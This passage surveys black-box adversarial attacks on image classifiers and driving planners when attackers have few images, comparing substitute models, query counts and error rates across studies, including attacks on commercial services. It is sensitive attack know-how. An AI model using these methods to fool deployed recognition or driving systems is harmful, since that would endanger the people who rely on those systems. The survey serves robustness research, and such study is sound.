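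Wu and colleagues also allow a large perturbation, with an L2 norm of up to about 4,000, twice the limit used by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. On 224 by 224 images, a perturbation with an L-infinity limit of 10 has an L2 norm of at most about 3,880, and it reaches that only if every pixel value changes by the full 10. When Wu and colleagues reduced the L2 norm to about 1,120, the 500-image perturbation fooled ResNet-50 on only 8.0% of images.

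At the larger size, the attack did better than two older methods that had access to VGG-16's parameters and used the same number of images. The iterative method reached 57.8% on VGG-16, and the method of Khrulkov and Oseledets reached 56.4%. But dynamic maximin, which makes better use of the parameters, reached 96.8% on VGG-16 with 500 images and a total change no larger than 3,880.

### Current generators on other architectures

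Most of these transfer results are for convolutional networks, many of them close relatives. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers a wider range, including vision transformers and classifiers with defences. They tested seven attacks that train or use a generative model, with an L-infinity budget of 16, on 1,000 images. This table gives error rates for four of them and, in the last row, for the strongest attack on individual images:

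| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT (transformer) | Swin (transformer) | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 99.8% | 98.8% | 53.5% | 94.1% | 41.1% |
| CDTP | 99.2% | 95.9% | 38.3% | 68.7% | 42.1% |
| DSVA | 90.3% | 89.3% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 42.5% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 90.1% | 79.8% | 18.1% | 27.0% | 41.2% |
| OPS (no generator) | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% |

LTP, the best generator overall, learns to push the substitute's internal features for the perturbed image away from those for the clean one. It succeeds almost every time on standard convolutional networks and about half the time on ViT. Even the weakest generator in the benchmark scored 38.4% on the adversarially trained network, so that network's ordinary mistakes probably account for much of every generator's score on it.

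Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the substitute unless they specified otherwise, but three of the four generators in the table scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, by at least 20 points, or by two points when scores were near 100%. Some of them may therefore have been trained against a different network, in which case part of the table would measure white-box success. The benchmark does not vary the number of training images, so it can't show whether LTP would still score 99% on Inception-v3 with a few hundred.

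OPS, in the last row, is relevant to an attacker with little data because it needs no training images beyond the one under attack. It optimises each perturbation separately, using random transformations of the image and random changes to the substitute. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, it beat every generator on ViT by more than 30 points. The number of training images limits only an attacker who wants a reusable perturbation or a generator.

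Zhang and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction, from transformers to convolutional networks. With a budget of 10, their universal perturbations changed between 39.5% and 54.6% of labels on average, depending on which of four transformers served as the substitute. They don't say how many training images they used for this test.

### Driving planners with almost no transfer

Outside image classification, two systems that do the same job can have too little in common for a perturbation to transfer between them. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners for self-driving cars. Each planner takes camera images, scores a fixed set of possible paths and picks the highest-scoring one. Three belong to the GTRS family, and the fourth is DiffusionDrive. For each planner, the researchers trained a universal perturbation over several driving scenarios,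 then applied it unchanged to the other three.

The reported transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners was near zero. Within the GTRS family, transfer was partial. A perturbation trained on GTRS-DP cut that planner's driving score from 0.87 to 0.09, where 1 is best, but cut GTRS-Dense's score only from 0.86 to 0.78.

Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the difference to shared components. GTRS-DP and GTRS-Dense share an image-processing network and an input size of 512 by 2,048 pixels. DiffusionDrive uses a different network and shrinks its input to 256 by 1,024, which may remove much of a perturbation's fine pattern before the network processes it. Most of the ImageNet classifiers in the transfer experiments, by contrast, take images of about the same size.

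The paper also reports a 100% attack success rate for transfer within the GTRS family, but this figure is misleading on its own because it counts any fall in the driving score, however small. In a separate test on one driving log, a patch with a random texture also had a 100% success rate against the third GTRS planner, which still scored 0.82.

Bouzidi and colleagues did not vary the number of scenarios used for training. More scenarios would probably not have improved transfer between the two families much, since the perturbations already worked well on the planners that supplied the gradients. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest training against several planners at once and randomly resizing the images during training, but have not tested either idea.

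## Training a substitute classifier on part of the data

For many tasks, attackers can't download a pretrained classifier, so they have to train the substitute themselves. The substitute must then learn from the partial dataset what a downloaded network would already have stored in its parameters, especially the boundaries between classes.

Researchers who have tried this use gradient steps on the substitute to perturb each picture separately, instead of training a perturbation generator. Their results therefore show how good a substitute an attacker can build from a few pictures. An attacker who trained a generator against such a substitute would also face the usual difficulty of training a generator on few pictures.

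### Growing a dataset from seed pictures

The method of Papernot and colleagues needs a target that returns at least its top label. It has six steps:

1. The attacker collects a few seed pictures typical of the task, for instance ten of each digit.
2. The attacker chooses a design for the substitute. It only has to suit the kind of input, so a convolutional network will do for pictures.
3. The attacker sends the pictures to the target and records the label it returns for each.
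4. The attacker trains the substitute from scratch on these labels.
5. From each picture x the attacker makes a new one, x + λ·sgn(J(x)[y]). Here J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the substitute's class scores with respect to the pixels, and [y] picks out the row for the label y that the target gave.
6. The attacker adds the new pictures to the old ones, which doubles the set, and goes back to step 3.

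Step 5 moves every pixel up or down by λ, usually 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raises the substitute's score for y. Papernot and colleagues wanted to create new pictures by moving in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, because the target's labels there should reveal the most about its decision boundaries. They also tried querying the target with random noise, but substitutes trained this way failed to learn. Reversing the sign of λ every few rounds improved the substitute, perhaps because repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of the valid range.

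Suppose the attacker has 500 seed pictures and runs four rounds of training. The training sets contain 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 pictures. If the attacker keeps the labels from earlier rounds, they make 500 + 500 + 1,000 + 2,000 = 4,000 queries. Only 500 of the final 4,000 pictures are real.

Enlarging a set of n seed pictures ρ times takes n·2^ρ queries, because each enlargement doubles the set. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes a way to reduce this to n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). The attacker doubles the set only σ times, then adds κ pictures per round, made from randomly chosen existing ones. With 100 seeds and six enlargements, doubling every time takes 6,400 queries, while doubling three times and then adding 400 pictures a round takes 2,000.

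Papernot and colleagues tested the full version on MetaMind, an online service that trained a digit classifier on MNIST pictures they uploaded, without disclosing its design. The classifier was 94.97% accurate. With 150 seeds from MNIST's test set, their substitute reached 81.2% accuracy, and MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the pictures they perturbed against the substitute. When they instead used 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad as seeds, the substitute was only 67.0% accurate, but the error rate on MetaMind was still 78.72%. The seeds evidently don't have to come from the target's dataset. The allowed perturbation was very large, though. Each pixel could change by 0.3 of the full range, or about 77 out of 255, which leaves a digit readable but would badly damage a photograph.

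A second experiment, on 43 types of traffic sign, compared 500 seeds with 1,000. The 500-seed substitute was less accurate (60.1% against 71.4%), yet its perturbations fooled the target about as often or more often. Papernot and colleagues conclude that a substitute's accuracy isn't strongly related to how well its perturbations transfer. But the 500-seed substitute also had a different design from the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of seeds.

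The substitute's design can matter a good deal. In another test on digits, nine designs, all using 150 seeds, gave error rates between 43.5% and 75.7%, and the best was a copy of the target's design. Papernot and colleagues call this impact limited, but a range of 32 points seems large.

### The same method with 1% to 100% of the data

Mahmood and colleagues ran the method with different amounts of data to test defences. Their results on undefended classifiers give the most direct measurement of how much a partial dataset weakens the attack when the attacker has to build the substitute. The targets were a ResNet56 trained on CIFAR-10 and a VGG16 trained on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 small greyscale training pictures of clothing in ten classes. The substitute was a small network with four convolutional layers.

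They gave the attacker between 1% and 100% of the target's own training pictures as seeds and ran four rounds of training with λ = 0.1. They then used the untargeted momentum attack, which takes many small gradient steps and carries over part of each step into the next. The L-infinity budget was 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, or about 13 and 26 out of 255. The query counts in this table follow from the four rounds, which turn each seed into eight training pictures:

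| Share of data | CIFAR-10 seeds | Queries | Accuracy kept | Fashion-MNIST seeds | Queries | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 4,000 | 79.3% | 600 | 4,800 | 47.5% |
| 25% | 12,500 | 100,000 | 59.7% | 15,000 | 120,000 | 13.5% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 200,000 | 42.6% | 30,000 | 240,000 | 10.7% |
| 75% | 37,500 | 300,000 | 39.2% | 45,000 | 360,000 | 11.4% |
| 100% | 50,000 | 400,000 | 25.9% | 60,000 | 480,000 | 11.1% |

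The test pictures were probably ones that the target labelled correctly before the attack, because the CIFAR-10 classifier kept 99.5% accuracy under the weakest untargeted attack in the study but scores only 92.8% on ordinary test pictures. If so, every error came from the attack, which succeeded on 20.7% of pictures with 1% of the CIFAR-10 data and 74.1% with all of it.

Some perturbations failed to transfer however much data the attacker had. The Carlini-Wagner attack is designed to make a change just large enough to fool the substitute, and the CIFAR-10 classifier still scored 98.6% against it when the attacker had all the data. A perturbation that barely crosses the substitute's boundary will usually fall short of the target's. Targeted attacks also did poorly. With the targeted version of the momentum attack, the classifier's score fell from 97.6% with 1% of the data to 77.7% with all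 of it.

### Why data matter more without the target's parameters

On the same dataset, Hayes and Danezis's white-box generator kept 94% of its effect with a fifth of the training images, while the momentum attack kept only 54% with a quarter of them.

A white-box attacker gets a gradient of 3,072 numbers from every CIFAR-10 picture. An attacker who sees only the predicted label, one of ten, learns at most 3.3 bits per query, so 4,000 queries yield no more than about 13,000 bits. The substitute has to learn from those bits both what the classes look like and where the target separates them. If its boundaries are in the wrong places, changing a picture along its gradients will often leave the target's prediction unchanged.

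We can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from the pictures themselves. Every seed produced eight queries, so an attacker with 100 times as many pictures also made 100 times as many queries. The number of training updates grew in the same proportion if Mahmood and colleagues kept to their stated 100 passes in batches of 64. The last round would then have made about 6,300 updates with 1% of the data and 625,000 with all of it.

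An attacker with 500 seeds could keep doubling the set, passing 400,000 queries after ten enlargements, but it is doubtful that this would help. When Papernot and colleagues ran extra rounds after their digit substitute had stopped becoming more accurate, the success rate rose by three to nine points at perturbation budgets up to 0.3 and fell slightly at larger ones. Even the largest of these gains is much smaller than the 53-point gap to close on CIFAR-10.

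Querying the target can help an attacker more than having more training images. On Fashion-MNIST, the "pure" attacker, who has the whole labelled training set but sends no queries, succeeded on 64.9% of images, while an attacker with queries and a quarter of the data succeeded on 86.5%. On CIFAR-10, the pure attacker succeeded on 61.6%, about the same as an attacker with three quarters of the data and 300,000 queries (60.8%). The attackers with queries also trained on synthetic images, so their advantage doesn't come only from using the target's labels.

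### Why the two datasets differ

With 1% of the data, the attack succeeded more than twice as often on Fashion-MNIST as on CIFAR-10. Increasing the share beyond 25% hardly helped on Fashion-MNIST, partly because the attack already succeeded on nearly 90% of images.

One obvious reason is the perturbation limit, which is twice as large for Fashion-MNIST as for CIFAR-10 in the journal version of Mahmood and colleagues' paper. The Fashion-MNIST images are also simpler, each showing one garment in shades of grey, so a small network can probably learn the classes from fewer examples. Finally, VGG16 is a plain stack of convolutional layers like the substitute, whereas ResNet56 has connections that skip layers.

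These explanations don't easily account for the pure attack, which had the same budgets and targets but did almost equally well on the two datasets, at 64.9% and 61.6%. The large difference appears only when the attacker sends queries. One possible reason is the step size. Each enlargement moves every pixel by 0.1, which equals the budget on Fashion-MNIST but is twice the budget on CIFAR-10. The Fashion-MNIST attacker may therefore have been querying pictures at the distance where the attack would operate. This is a guess, which could be tested by repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment with steps of 0.05.

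### Targets that need more or less data

The defended classifiers show that the curve also depends on the target. This table gives the share of CIFAR-10 pictures on which the same attack failed:

| Target | 1% of data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.3% | 59.7% | 42.6% | 39.2% | 25.9% |
| k-WTA | 77.5% | 33.9% | 18.5% | 14.9% | 13.5% |
| ADP | 73.1% | 41.2% | 22.7% | 17.6% | 14.7% |
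| Odds | 89.7% | 75.8% | 61.1% | 58.8% | 57.8% |
| BUZz-8 | 99.3% | 97.1% | 94.7% | 94.2% | 92.6% |

Two of these defences, k-WTA and ADP, made the network easier to attack. k-WTA replaces the network's activation function with one that disrupts gradients, and ADP combines three networks trained to differ in their wrong answers. An attacker with half the data did better against either defence than an attacker with all the data did against the undefended network. Mahmood and colleagues attribute part of k-WTA's weakness to differences in software, but they have no explanation for ADP's.

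Odds and BUZz-8 can reject a picture that looks manipulated instead of labelling it. Odds checks how the class scores react to added noise, while BUZz-8 runs differently transformed copies of the picture through eight networks and returns a label only if all eight agree. Rejections count as failed attacks, which raises the defences' scores. They also leave the attacker with less training data, because the substitute can't be trained on a picture without a label. Both defences reduce accuracy on clean pictures, BUZz-8 by 17 points and Odds by 21.

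### Tens of pictures and no queries

In Li's no-box setting, the attacker has at most 20 labelled pictures from two classes. Ordinary training fails because the network memorises the pictures. Li trained standard classifiers on these small sets, using regularisation and altered copies of the pictures, but they correctly classified only 64% to 68% of new pictures from the two classes, compared with 50% for guessing. Perturbations made against these classifiers had little effect on ImageNet classifiers.

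Li trains an auto-encoder instead, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and builds a picture from the code. An ordinary auto-encoder learns to reproduce its input, so it overfits less but isn't trained to tell classes apart. In the "prototypical" version, the attacker picks one picture from each class as its prototype and trains the network to turn every picture of a class into that class's prototype, which requires the network to recognise the class. Li's strongest version has 20 decoders, each with its own pair of prototypes.

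The attack then changes a picture so that the network's output moves away from the prototype of its own class and towards one from the other class. For an output z, Li defines the probability of the right class as

p = exp(−‖z − own prototype‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − prototype‖²)

where the sum runs over the prototypes of both classes. The attacker takes 200 gradient steps to lower p, and another 100 to push the encoder's internal features further in the direction those steps found.

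Li tested this on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, or about 26 out of 255. The table gives accuracy averaged over eight classifiers:

| Substitute | Pictures it learned from | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean pictures) | – | 87.6% |
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.3% |
| Ordinary auto-encoder | 20 | 57.8% |
| Auto-encoder that straightens rotated pictures | 20 | 45.4% |
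| Prototypical auto-encoder, 20 decoders | 20 | 31.3% |
| Downloaded ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 36.3% |

The comparison with the downloaded network probably overstates the auto-encoder's advantage. Li appears to have used only the basic iterative attack on ResNet-50, without the additional steps on internal features. When the budget was reduced to 0.08, the ResNet-50 attack was stronger, lowering accuracy to 39.2%, compared with 43.1% for the auto-encoder. Still, 20 pictures were enough for a strong attack at a large budget.

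Li also attacked Clarifai's commercial system for recognising celebrities. Each substitute learned from ten face pictures of two people. The system's accuracy fell from 100% to 15.40% at a perturbation budget of 0.1, and to 33.67% at 0.08. Perturbations from a face-recognition network trained on millions of pictures reduced accuracy to 14.29% and 21.85% at the same budgets, so the large dataset helped mainly at the smaller budget.

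The attacker cannot reuse a substitute trained on the 20 pictures, because it covers only two classes and its training set includes the picture that the attacker wants to change. Attacking pictures from 500 classes requires training 250 substitutes, each for up to 15,000 steps. A perturbation generator is meant to avoid this repeated training.

### Attacking only the early layers

A single substitute can cover all classes if the attacker ignores most of its layers. In *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train an ordinary ResNet-18 classifier on 1,000 pictures from ImageNet's validation set and attack only its first layer. They rely on earlier findings that a network's first layers learn much the same features from a few pictures as from millions. The later layers, which combine these features into classes, need far more data.

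The attacker picks a guide picture with a different label and changes the source picture until its first-layer features resemble the guide's. Sun and colleagues also allow for the first layer being slightly wrong. Let w be the layer's weights and suppose the target's weights are w + wA for some matrix A. Then

(w + wA)x = w(x + Ax)

so an error in the weights has the same effect as a change in the picture. The attacker doesn't know A, but can look for a perturbation that still works after the worst small changes to the source and guide pictures. Dynamic maximin optimisation protects a universal perturbation against differences between networks in a similar way.

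These are average accuracies over seven ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 0.1. The columns are four standard ways of computing the perturbation, and accuracy on clean pictures was 67.0%:

| Substitute and layers attacked | PGD | MI | DI | TI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pictures, whole network | 50.3% | 40.7% | 44.2% | 49.0% |
| 1,000 pictures, first layer | 26.7% | 26.2% | 25.7% | 24.8% |
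| 1,000 pictures, first layer, allowing for errors | 17.4% | 18.7% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| Full training set, whole network | 14.3% | 13.7% | 9.7% | 12.0% |

Sun and colleagues report that their attack comes within 3% of attacks that use the complete training data. That holds for PGD, the weakest of the four with full data, but the gap is eight points for DI, the strongest. In the first two rows, attacking one layer instead of the whole network lowered the remaining accuracy by 15 to 24 points with the same 1,000 images. Much of the damage from scarce data evidently comes from the later layers.

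They also varied the number of pictures:

| Pictures | 2 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy left | 39.4% | 29.9% | 25.4% | 23.2% | 19.7% | 17.4% | 15.8% | 14.2% |

An attacker with 50 pictures could therefore reduce accuracy from 67.0% to 25.4% without queries or a ready-made classifier, though only with a perturbation budget 2.5 times the usual one for universal perturbations. Labels made little difference: when Sun and colleagues used 1,000 unlabelled pictures and trained the substitute to match altered copies of the same picture, accuracy fell to 18.1%, compared with 17.4% with labels.

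Their comparison with Li's attack is unreliable. They list an average accuracy of 29.3% under Li's attack, apparently copied from Li's paper, where the same classifiers were 87.1% accurate on the clean test pictures. On their own clean test pictures, the classifiers were 67.0% accurate. Li's attack left 34% of the clean accuracy and theirs left 26%, so their lead is probably real but smaller than the 12 points in their table.

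The first-layer attack has an advantage against adversarially trained networks. One such network, trained to resist changes of up to 4 out of 255, was 55.6% accurate on clean pictures. Its accuracy fell to 48.1% under an attack from the full-data substitute and to 29.1% under the first-layer attack. The perturbations were about six times as large as those the network was trained to resist.

### Substitutes trained on synthetic pictures

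If the target accepts queries, an attacker can train the substitute without real pictures. In *DaST*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020) train a second network to generate pictures for the target to label. Unlike a perturbation generator, this network produces whole synthetic pictures, which the attacker uses only as training data.

In each round, the picture-making network turns random noise into a batch of pictures, and the attacker sends them to the target. The attacker then trains the substitute to give the same answers as the target. Meanwhile the picture-making network learns to produce pictures on which the two disagree. If d is the size of the disagreement, the substitute's loss is d and the other network's loss is

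e^(−d) + 0.2·C

The first term becomes smaller as the disagreement grows. Without the second term, C, the network might keep producing pictures of only one or two classes. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues give the network a separate branch for each class, and C penalises a branch whose pictures the substitute puts in the wrong class. They compute C from the substitute's predictions because using the target's would require the target's gradients.

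They attacked a digit classifier from a Microsoft Azure tutorial that was 91.9% accurate. Their perturbations succeeded on 98.35% of pictures when the substitute learned from only the target's predicted labels, and on 96.42% when it learned from the target's probabilities. A substitute trained on MNIST's own training pictures and labels reached only 66.25%, which again suggests that learning from the target's outputs can help an attack more than having its training data.

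The attack leveled off after about 20 million queries when the target returned only labels, and after about 2 million when it returned probabilities. Probabilities reduce the number of queries needed because they show how close a picture is to each class.

The same attack was less successful on CIFAR-10. With VGG-16 as the target and ResNet-50 as the substitute, it succeeded on 59.7% of pictures when the attacker saw probabilities and 28.4% when the attacker saw only labels. The substitutes were 25% and 20% accurate, respectively, compared with 10% for guessing. The choice of substitute had a larger effect. With probabilities, the success rate was 31.7% for a ResNet-18 substitute and 93.1% for VGG-13, which has a similar design to the target. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design can't count on the higher rate.

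### The exchange between pictures and queries

None of the attackers in this table used a classifier that someone else had trained, although Li used a ready-made face detector to align the faces. The error rates for MetaMind, ImageNet and Clarifai include any mistakes the classifiers made on clean pictures.

| Attack | Target | Real pictures | Queries | Budget (0–1 scale) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
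| Papernot and colleagues | MetaMind digits | 100, drawn by hand | 6,400 | 0.3 | 78.7% |
| Papernot and colleagues | MetaMind digits | 150 | 9,600 | 0.3 | 84.2% |
| Mahmood and colleagues, adaptive | CIFAR-10 | 500 | 4,000 | 0.05 | 20.7% |
| Mahmood and colleagues, adaptive | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 400,000 | 0.05 | 74.1% |
| Mahmood and colleagues, pure | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | none | 0.05 | 61.6% |
| Li | eight ImageNet classifiers | 20 per substitute | none | 0.1 | 68.7% |
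| Li | Clarifai faces | 10 per substitute | none | 0.1 | 84.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | seven ImageNet classifiers | 1,000 | none | 0.1 | 82.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues, labels | Azure digits | none | 20 million | about 4.7 in L2 | 98.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues, probabilities | Azure digits | none | 2 million | about 4.8 in L2 | 96.4% |

In the digit attacks, a few minutes of drawing seem to have saved millions of queries. Papernot and colleagues needed 6,400 labels with 100 hand-drawn digits, while Zhou and colleagues used about 3,000 times as many labels with no images. Zhou and colleagues also achieved a higher success rate with smaller changes, since the change of 0.3 at each of 784 pixels in Papernot and colleagues' attack can have an L2 norm of up to 8.4. Because of these differences, and because the targets differed, the ratio is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

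The query-free attacks worked with few images by allowing larger perturbations. Li et al. and Sun et al. used twice the perturbation budget of the CIFAR-10 experiment, and neither group compared its attacks with query-based substitutes on the same target.

An attacker who can query the target can also attack it without a substitute. Zhou and colleagues compare their method with the boundary attack, which perturbs one picture at a time using only the target's labels. The boundary attack succeeded on every picture with changes of about the same size and needed about 670 queries for each. At that rate, the twenty million queries used to train a substitute without real pictures would be enough to attack about 30,000 pictures directly, so that substitute saves queries only for an attacker with more pictures than that. The substitute grown from 100 drawings took 6,400 queries, so it would save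 queries after about ten pictures.

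## What knowing the classes contributes

Most of the attackers described so far knew which classes the target distinguishes. Hayes and Danezis concluded from their CIFAR-10 experiment that this "structure" is all an attacker must know. But knowing the classes can mean having the list of labels, having pictures from every class, or having a substitute model that tells the same classes apart.

An attacker can have the class names, images of the classes or a network that recognises them without having all three. Someone attacking a classifier of 200 bird species might find the species names in its documentation but have no photographs, or might have thousands of unsorted bird photographs but no network that recognises the species. Hayes and Danezis's attacker had all three, because the frozen classifier in the training loop was the target.

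The list of classes alone helps little in an untargeted attack, because the attacker can train the generator without true labels. It matters more in a targeted attack, where the attacker has to specify in some way which wrong label the model should predict.

### Pictures from every class

Huang and colleagues tested class coverage by keeping the number of pictures fixed and changing how many classes they came from. The target was ResNet-50, and the attacker could read its parameters. These are fooling rates for the standard method and for their repeated tile, with eight or sixteen tiles in each direction:

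| Pictures | Classes | Standard | Eight tiles | Sixteen tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 21.4% | 28.8% | 55.9% |
| 10 | 10 | 22.0% | 71.7% | 37.6% |
| 100 | 1 | 22.9% | 87.7% | 81.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 25.8% | 87.8% | 75.6% |
| 100 | 100 | 23.2% | 80.0% | 75.1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 79.0% | 93.4% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 75.0% | 93.3% | 81.3% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 76.6% | 93.9% | 73.6% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 80.3% | 92.7% | 78.5% |

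With 1,000 pictures, the number of classes they came from made almost no difference to the standard method. A perturbation computed from pictures of a single class changed 79.0% of labels across the whole validation set, compared with 80.3% when every picture came from a different class. This is probably because a universal perturbation tends to push most pictures towards one dominant label. If a perturbation makes ResNet-50 label a truck "coral", it will probably do the same to a teapot, so the attacker can find it without any pictures of teapots.

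With ten pictures, drawing them from ten classes instead of one worked far better when there were eight tiles in each direction, but worse when there were sixteen. A search with so few pictures may succeed or fail for reasons that have little to do with classes.

Shafahi and colleagues saw a sharp improvement once their pictures outnumbered ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In the table, Huang and colleagues' standard method made a similar jump between 100 and 1,000 pictures, even when all of them came from one class. The threshold therefore probably depends more on the number of pictures or training updates than on covering the classes, although the two groups attacked different networks.

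Other attacks have also worked with fewer pictures than classes. Khrulkov and Oseledets needed no more than 64 pictures, and Wu and colleagues used 32, which they note could not include every ImageNet label. Data-free attacks use no pictures of any class. But all these attackers could read the target's parameters or query it, so they were learning from a network that already distinguished all 1,000 classes.

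### Substitutes that know fewer classes

An attacker without access to the target may have a substitute that distinguishes only some of the target's classes, but researchers have seldom tested this case. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 earlier attacks. In all 18, the substitute and the target had labels in common, and in at least 15 they also shared training data. The list is not a systematic sample. The practice continues in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which measures its attacks on 1,000 pictures with ImageNet labels.

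To remove this help, Jalwana and colleagues built their own dataset. They wrote a program that collected about two million pictures for ImageNet's 1,000 class names from services such as Flickr and Google. Their experiments used 25 classes, mostly things seen outdoors. They removed irrelevant pictures by hand, which cut the data by about a quarter. Each class had about 1,000 training pictures.

They trained substitutes with 2, 14 or 25 classes (24 in their tables). A two-class substitute separated one class, such as "tank", from everything else. They trained generators that take noise as input, based on the design of Poursaeed and colleagues, against one or more substitutes at a time. The targets were ready-made ImageNet versions of ResNet-50, VGG-13 and MobileNet-V2.

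This table shows how many percentage points the targets' accuracy fell on average. In the last column, the substitutes were ready-made ImageNet classifiers, so they shared training data and all 1,000 labels with the targets.

| Substitutes attacked together | 2 classes | 14 classes | 24 classes | 1,000 classes, shared data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.63 | 40.33 | 53.89 | 57.80 |
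| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | – | 54.71 | 57.13 | 67.50 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | – | 61.02 | 58.11 | 71.93 |

With three substitutes, going from 2 to 24 classes increased the drop by 20 points and brought it within four points of the result with shared data and labels. With four substitutes, the remaining gap was between 10 and 14 points. This gap can't be attributed to the labels alone, because the ready-made substitutes were also trained on over a million pictures, many of which were used to train the targets.

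Jalwana and colleagues conclude that more classes in the substitute generally mean better transfer. The trend is plausible, but the substitutes with more classes were also trained on more pictures. At about 1,000 pictures per class, the 14-class substitutes had roughly 14,000 and the 24-class ones roughly 24,000. Separating the two effects would require comparing substitutes trained on the same total number of pictures, such as 2,000 from each of 12 classes against 1,000 from each of 24.

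Contrary to the trend, the drop with two ResNets in the group was larger for 14 classes (61.0 points) than for 24 (58.1 points). The choice of substitutes mattered about as much as the number of classes. Adding ResNet-34 to the first group increased the drop by 21 points at 14 classes, slightly more than that group gained by going from 2 classes to 24.

The names of the added classes suggest that the substitute's labels don't have to match the target's. The first 14 classes in the paper's list, including "tank", "koala" and "submarine", are all ImageNet labels. Of the remaining 11, which include "food", "pet", "ball game" and "water polo", only "cock" is an ImageNet label. Jalwana and colleagues say they took the classes in order. If they mean the order of their list, the targets could not output almost any of the classes added between 14 and 24. Yet the drop rose by nearly 14 points with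 three substitutes. The extra classes and pictures may have helped by giving the substitutes more general features. Labels such as "bird" still overlap with ImageNet in meaning, since ImageNet has dozens of bird species.

The attacker knew more about the target than "pure black-box" implies. The pictures used to train and test the generators came from only six classes: trailer truck, tank, police van, military uniform, gorilla and koala. All six are ImageNet labels, and every substitute was trained on at least one of them. The experiment didn't test pictures from a class the attacker had never considered. ImageNet's makers also gathered pictures from Flickr and search engines, so the attacker's pictures came from much the same source as the target's, even if the collections didn't overlap.

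Varying the generator's input noise helped here, whereas fixed noise had been slightly better in Hayes and Danezis's white-box test on CIFAR-10. Against two-class substitutes, a smaller version of the generator caused a drop of 14.3 points with fixed noise and 20.5 points with new noise each time. Jalwana and colleagues suggest that a generator producing a single pattern overfits to the substitute.

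They also reversed the experiment, using ImageNet classifiers as substitutes and their own networks as targets. The drop was 29 to 34 points for two-class targets, 32 to 44 for 14-class targets and 27 to 59 for 24-class targets. They infer that transfer improves as the substitute and target get closer in number of classes, and that two-class networks are inherently more robust.

Neither conclusion is secure. The lowest figure, 27.3, came from a 24-class group. The measure also favours two-class targets. If a universal perturbation makes a network give every picture the same label, accuracy on a balanced test falls only to 50% with two classes, but to about 4% with 24. The two-class networks averaged about 92% accuracy, so such a perturbation could lower it by at most about 42 points.

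In a final experiment, the attacker could query the target. They gradually altered pictures of one class towards another, found the points where the target's label changed, and trained two-class substitutes on pictures from either side of those points. This improved the attack by only about 5% over the version without queries, although it used 10,000 pictures per class. For two-class substitutes, learning the target's class boundaries seems to have helped less than learning more classes.

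### Substitutes that know different classes

Huang and colleagues computed each perturbation against an ImageNet classifier, resized it and added it to the input images of a network with the same architecture trained on another dataset. The standard perturbations changed between 46.5% and 89.3% of labels on four CIFAR-10 classifiers. On Places-365, a scene dataset with 365 classes, they changed 39.1% of labels for ResNet-50 and 35.8% for MobileNet-v2.

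On CIFAR-10, knowing the classes could have added little in the best cases. The tile repeated eight times in each direction changed 85.4% to 89.0% of CIFAR-10 labels when the attacker computed it on ImageNet. The best perturbations that Huang and colleagues computed on CIFAR-10 changed about 90%, which is close to the most a perturbation can achieve by pushing every picture towards one label, because a tenth of the pictures already have that label. However, the attacker needed to know the target's architecture.

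*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) dropped that requirement. The attacker has ImageNet's training set and a substitute classifier trained on it, but knows nothing about the target's classes, data or design and sends it no queries. The attacker trains a generator that takes an image as input and perturbs it so that the substitute's mid-level features differ as much as possible from those for the clean image. The loss contains no labels, and training doesn't use the substitute's final layers, which turn features into ImageNet classes.

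In a second version, they randomly vary the average and spread of the pixel values during training. Both differ between image collections. The spread in ImageNet, for instance, is about twice that in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

This table shows the targets' accuracy after attacks with VGG-16 as the substitute and an L-infinity budget of 10. The last three rows are averages over three networks.

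| Target's task | Classes | Clean | Basic version | With varied pixel values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.8% | 57.4% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 74.3% | 22.5% | 20.8% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 77.6% | 69.5% | 67.6% |
| SVHN (digits) | 10 | 96.0% | 90.4% | 88.0% |
| Bird species | 200 | 86.9% | 47.9% | 42.5% |
| Car models | 196 | 93.6% | 59.9% | 48.9% |
| Aircraft models | 100 | 92.1% | 45.4% | 38.2% |

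Hayes and Danezis's 50-picture generator had the target's parameters and examples of every class, and it produced a 17.1% error rate. The generator in the CIFAR-10 row, trained on ImageNet, had neither, yet at nearly the same budget it raised a different CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate from 6.2% to as much as 47.2%. Although it could also adapt its output to each picture, a large collection of unrelated pictures, together with a classifier trained on them, evidently can be worth more than a few pictures of the right classes.

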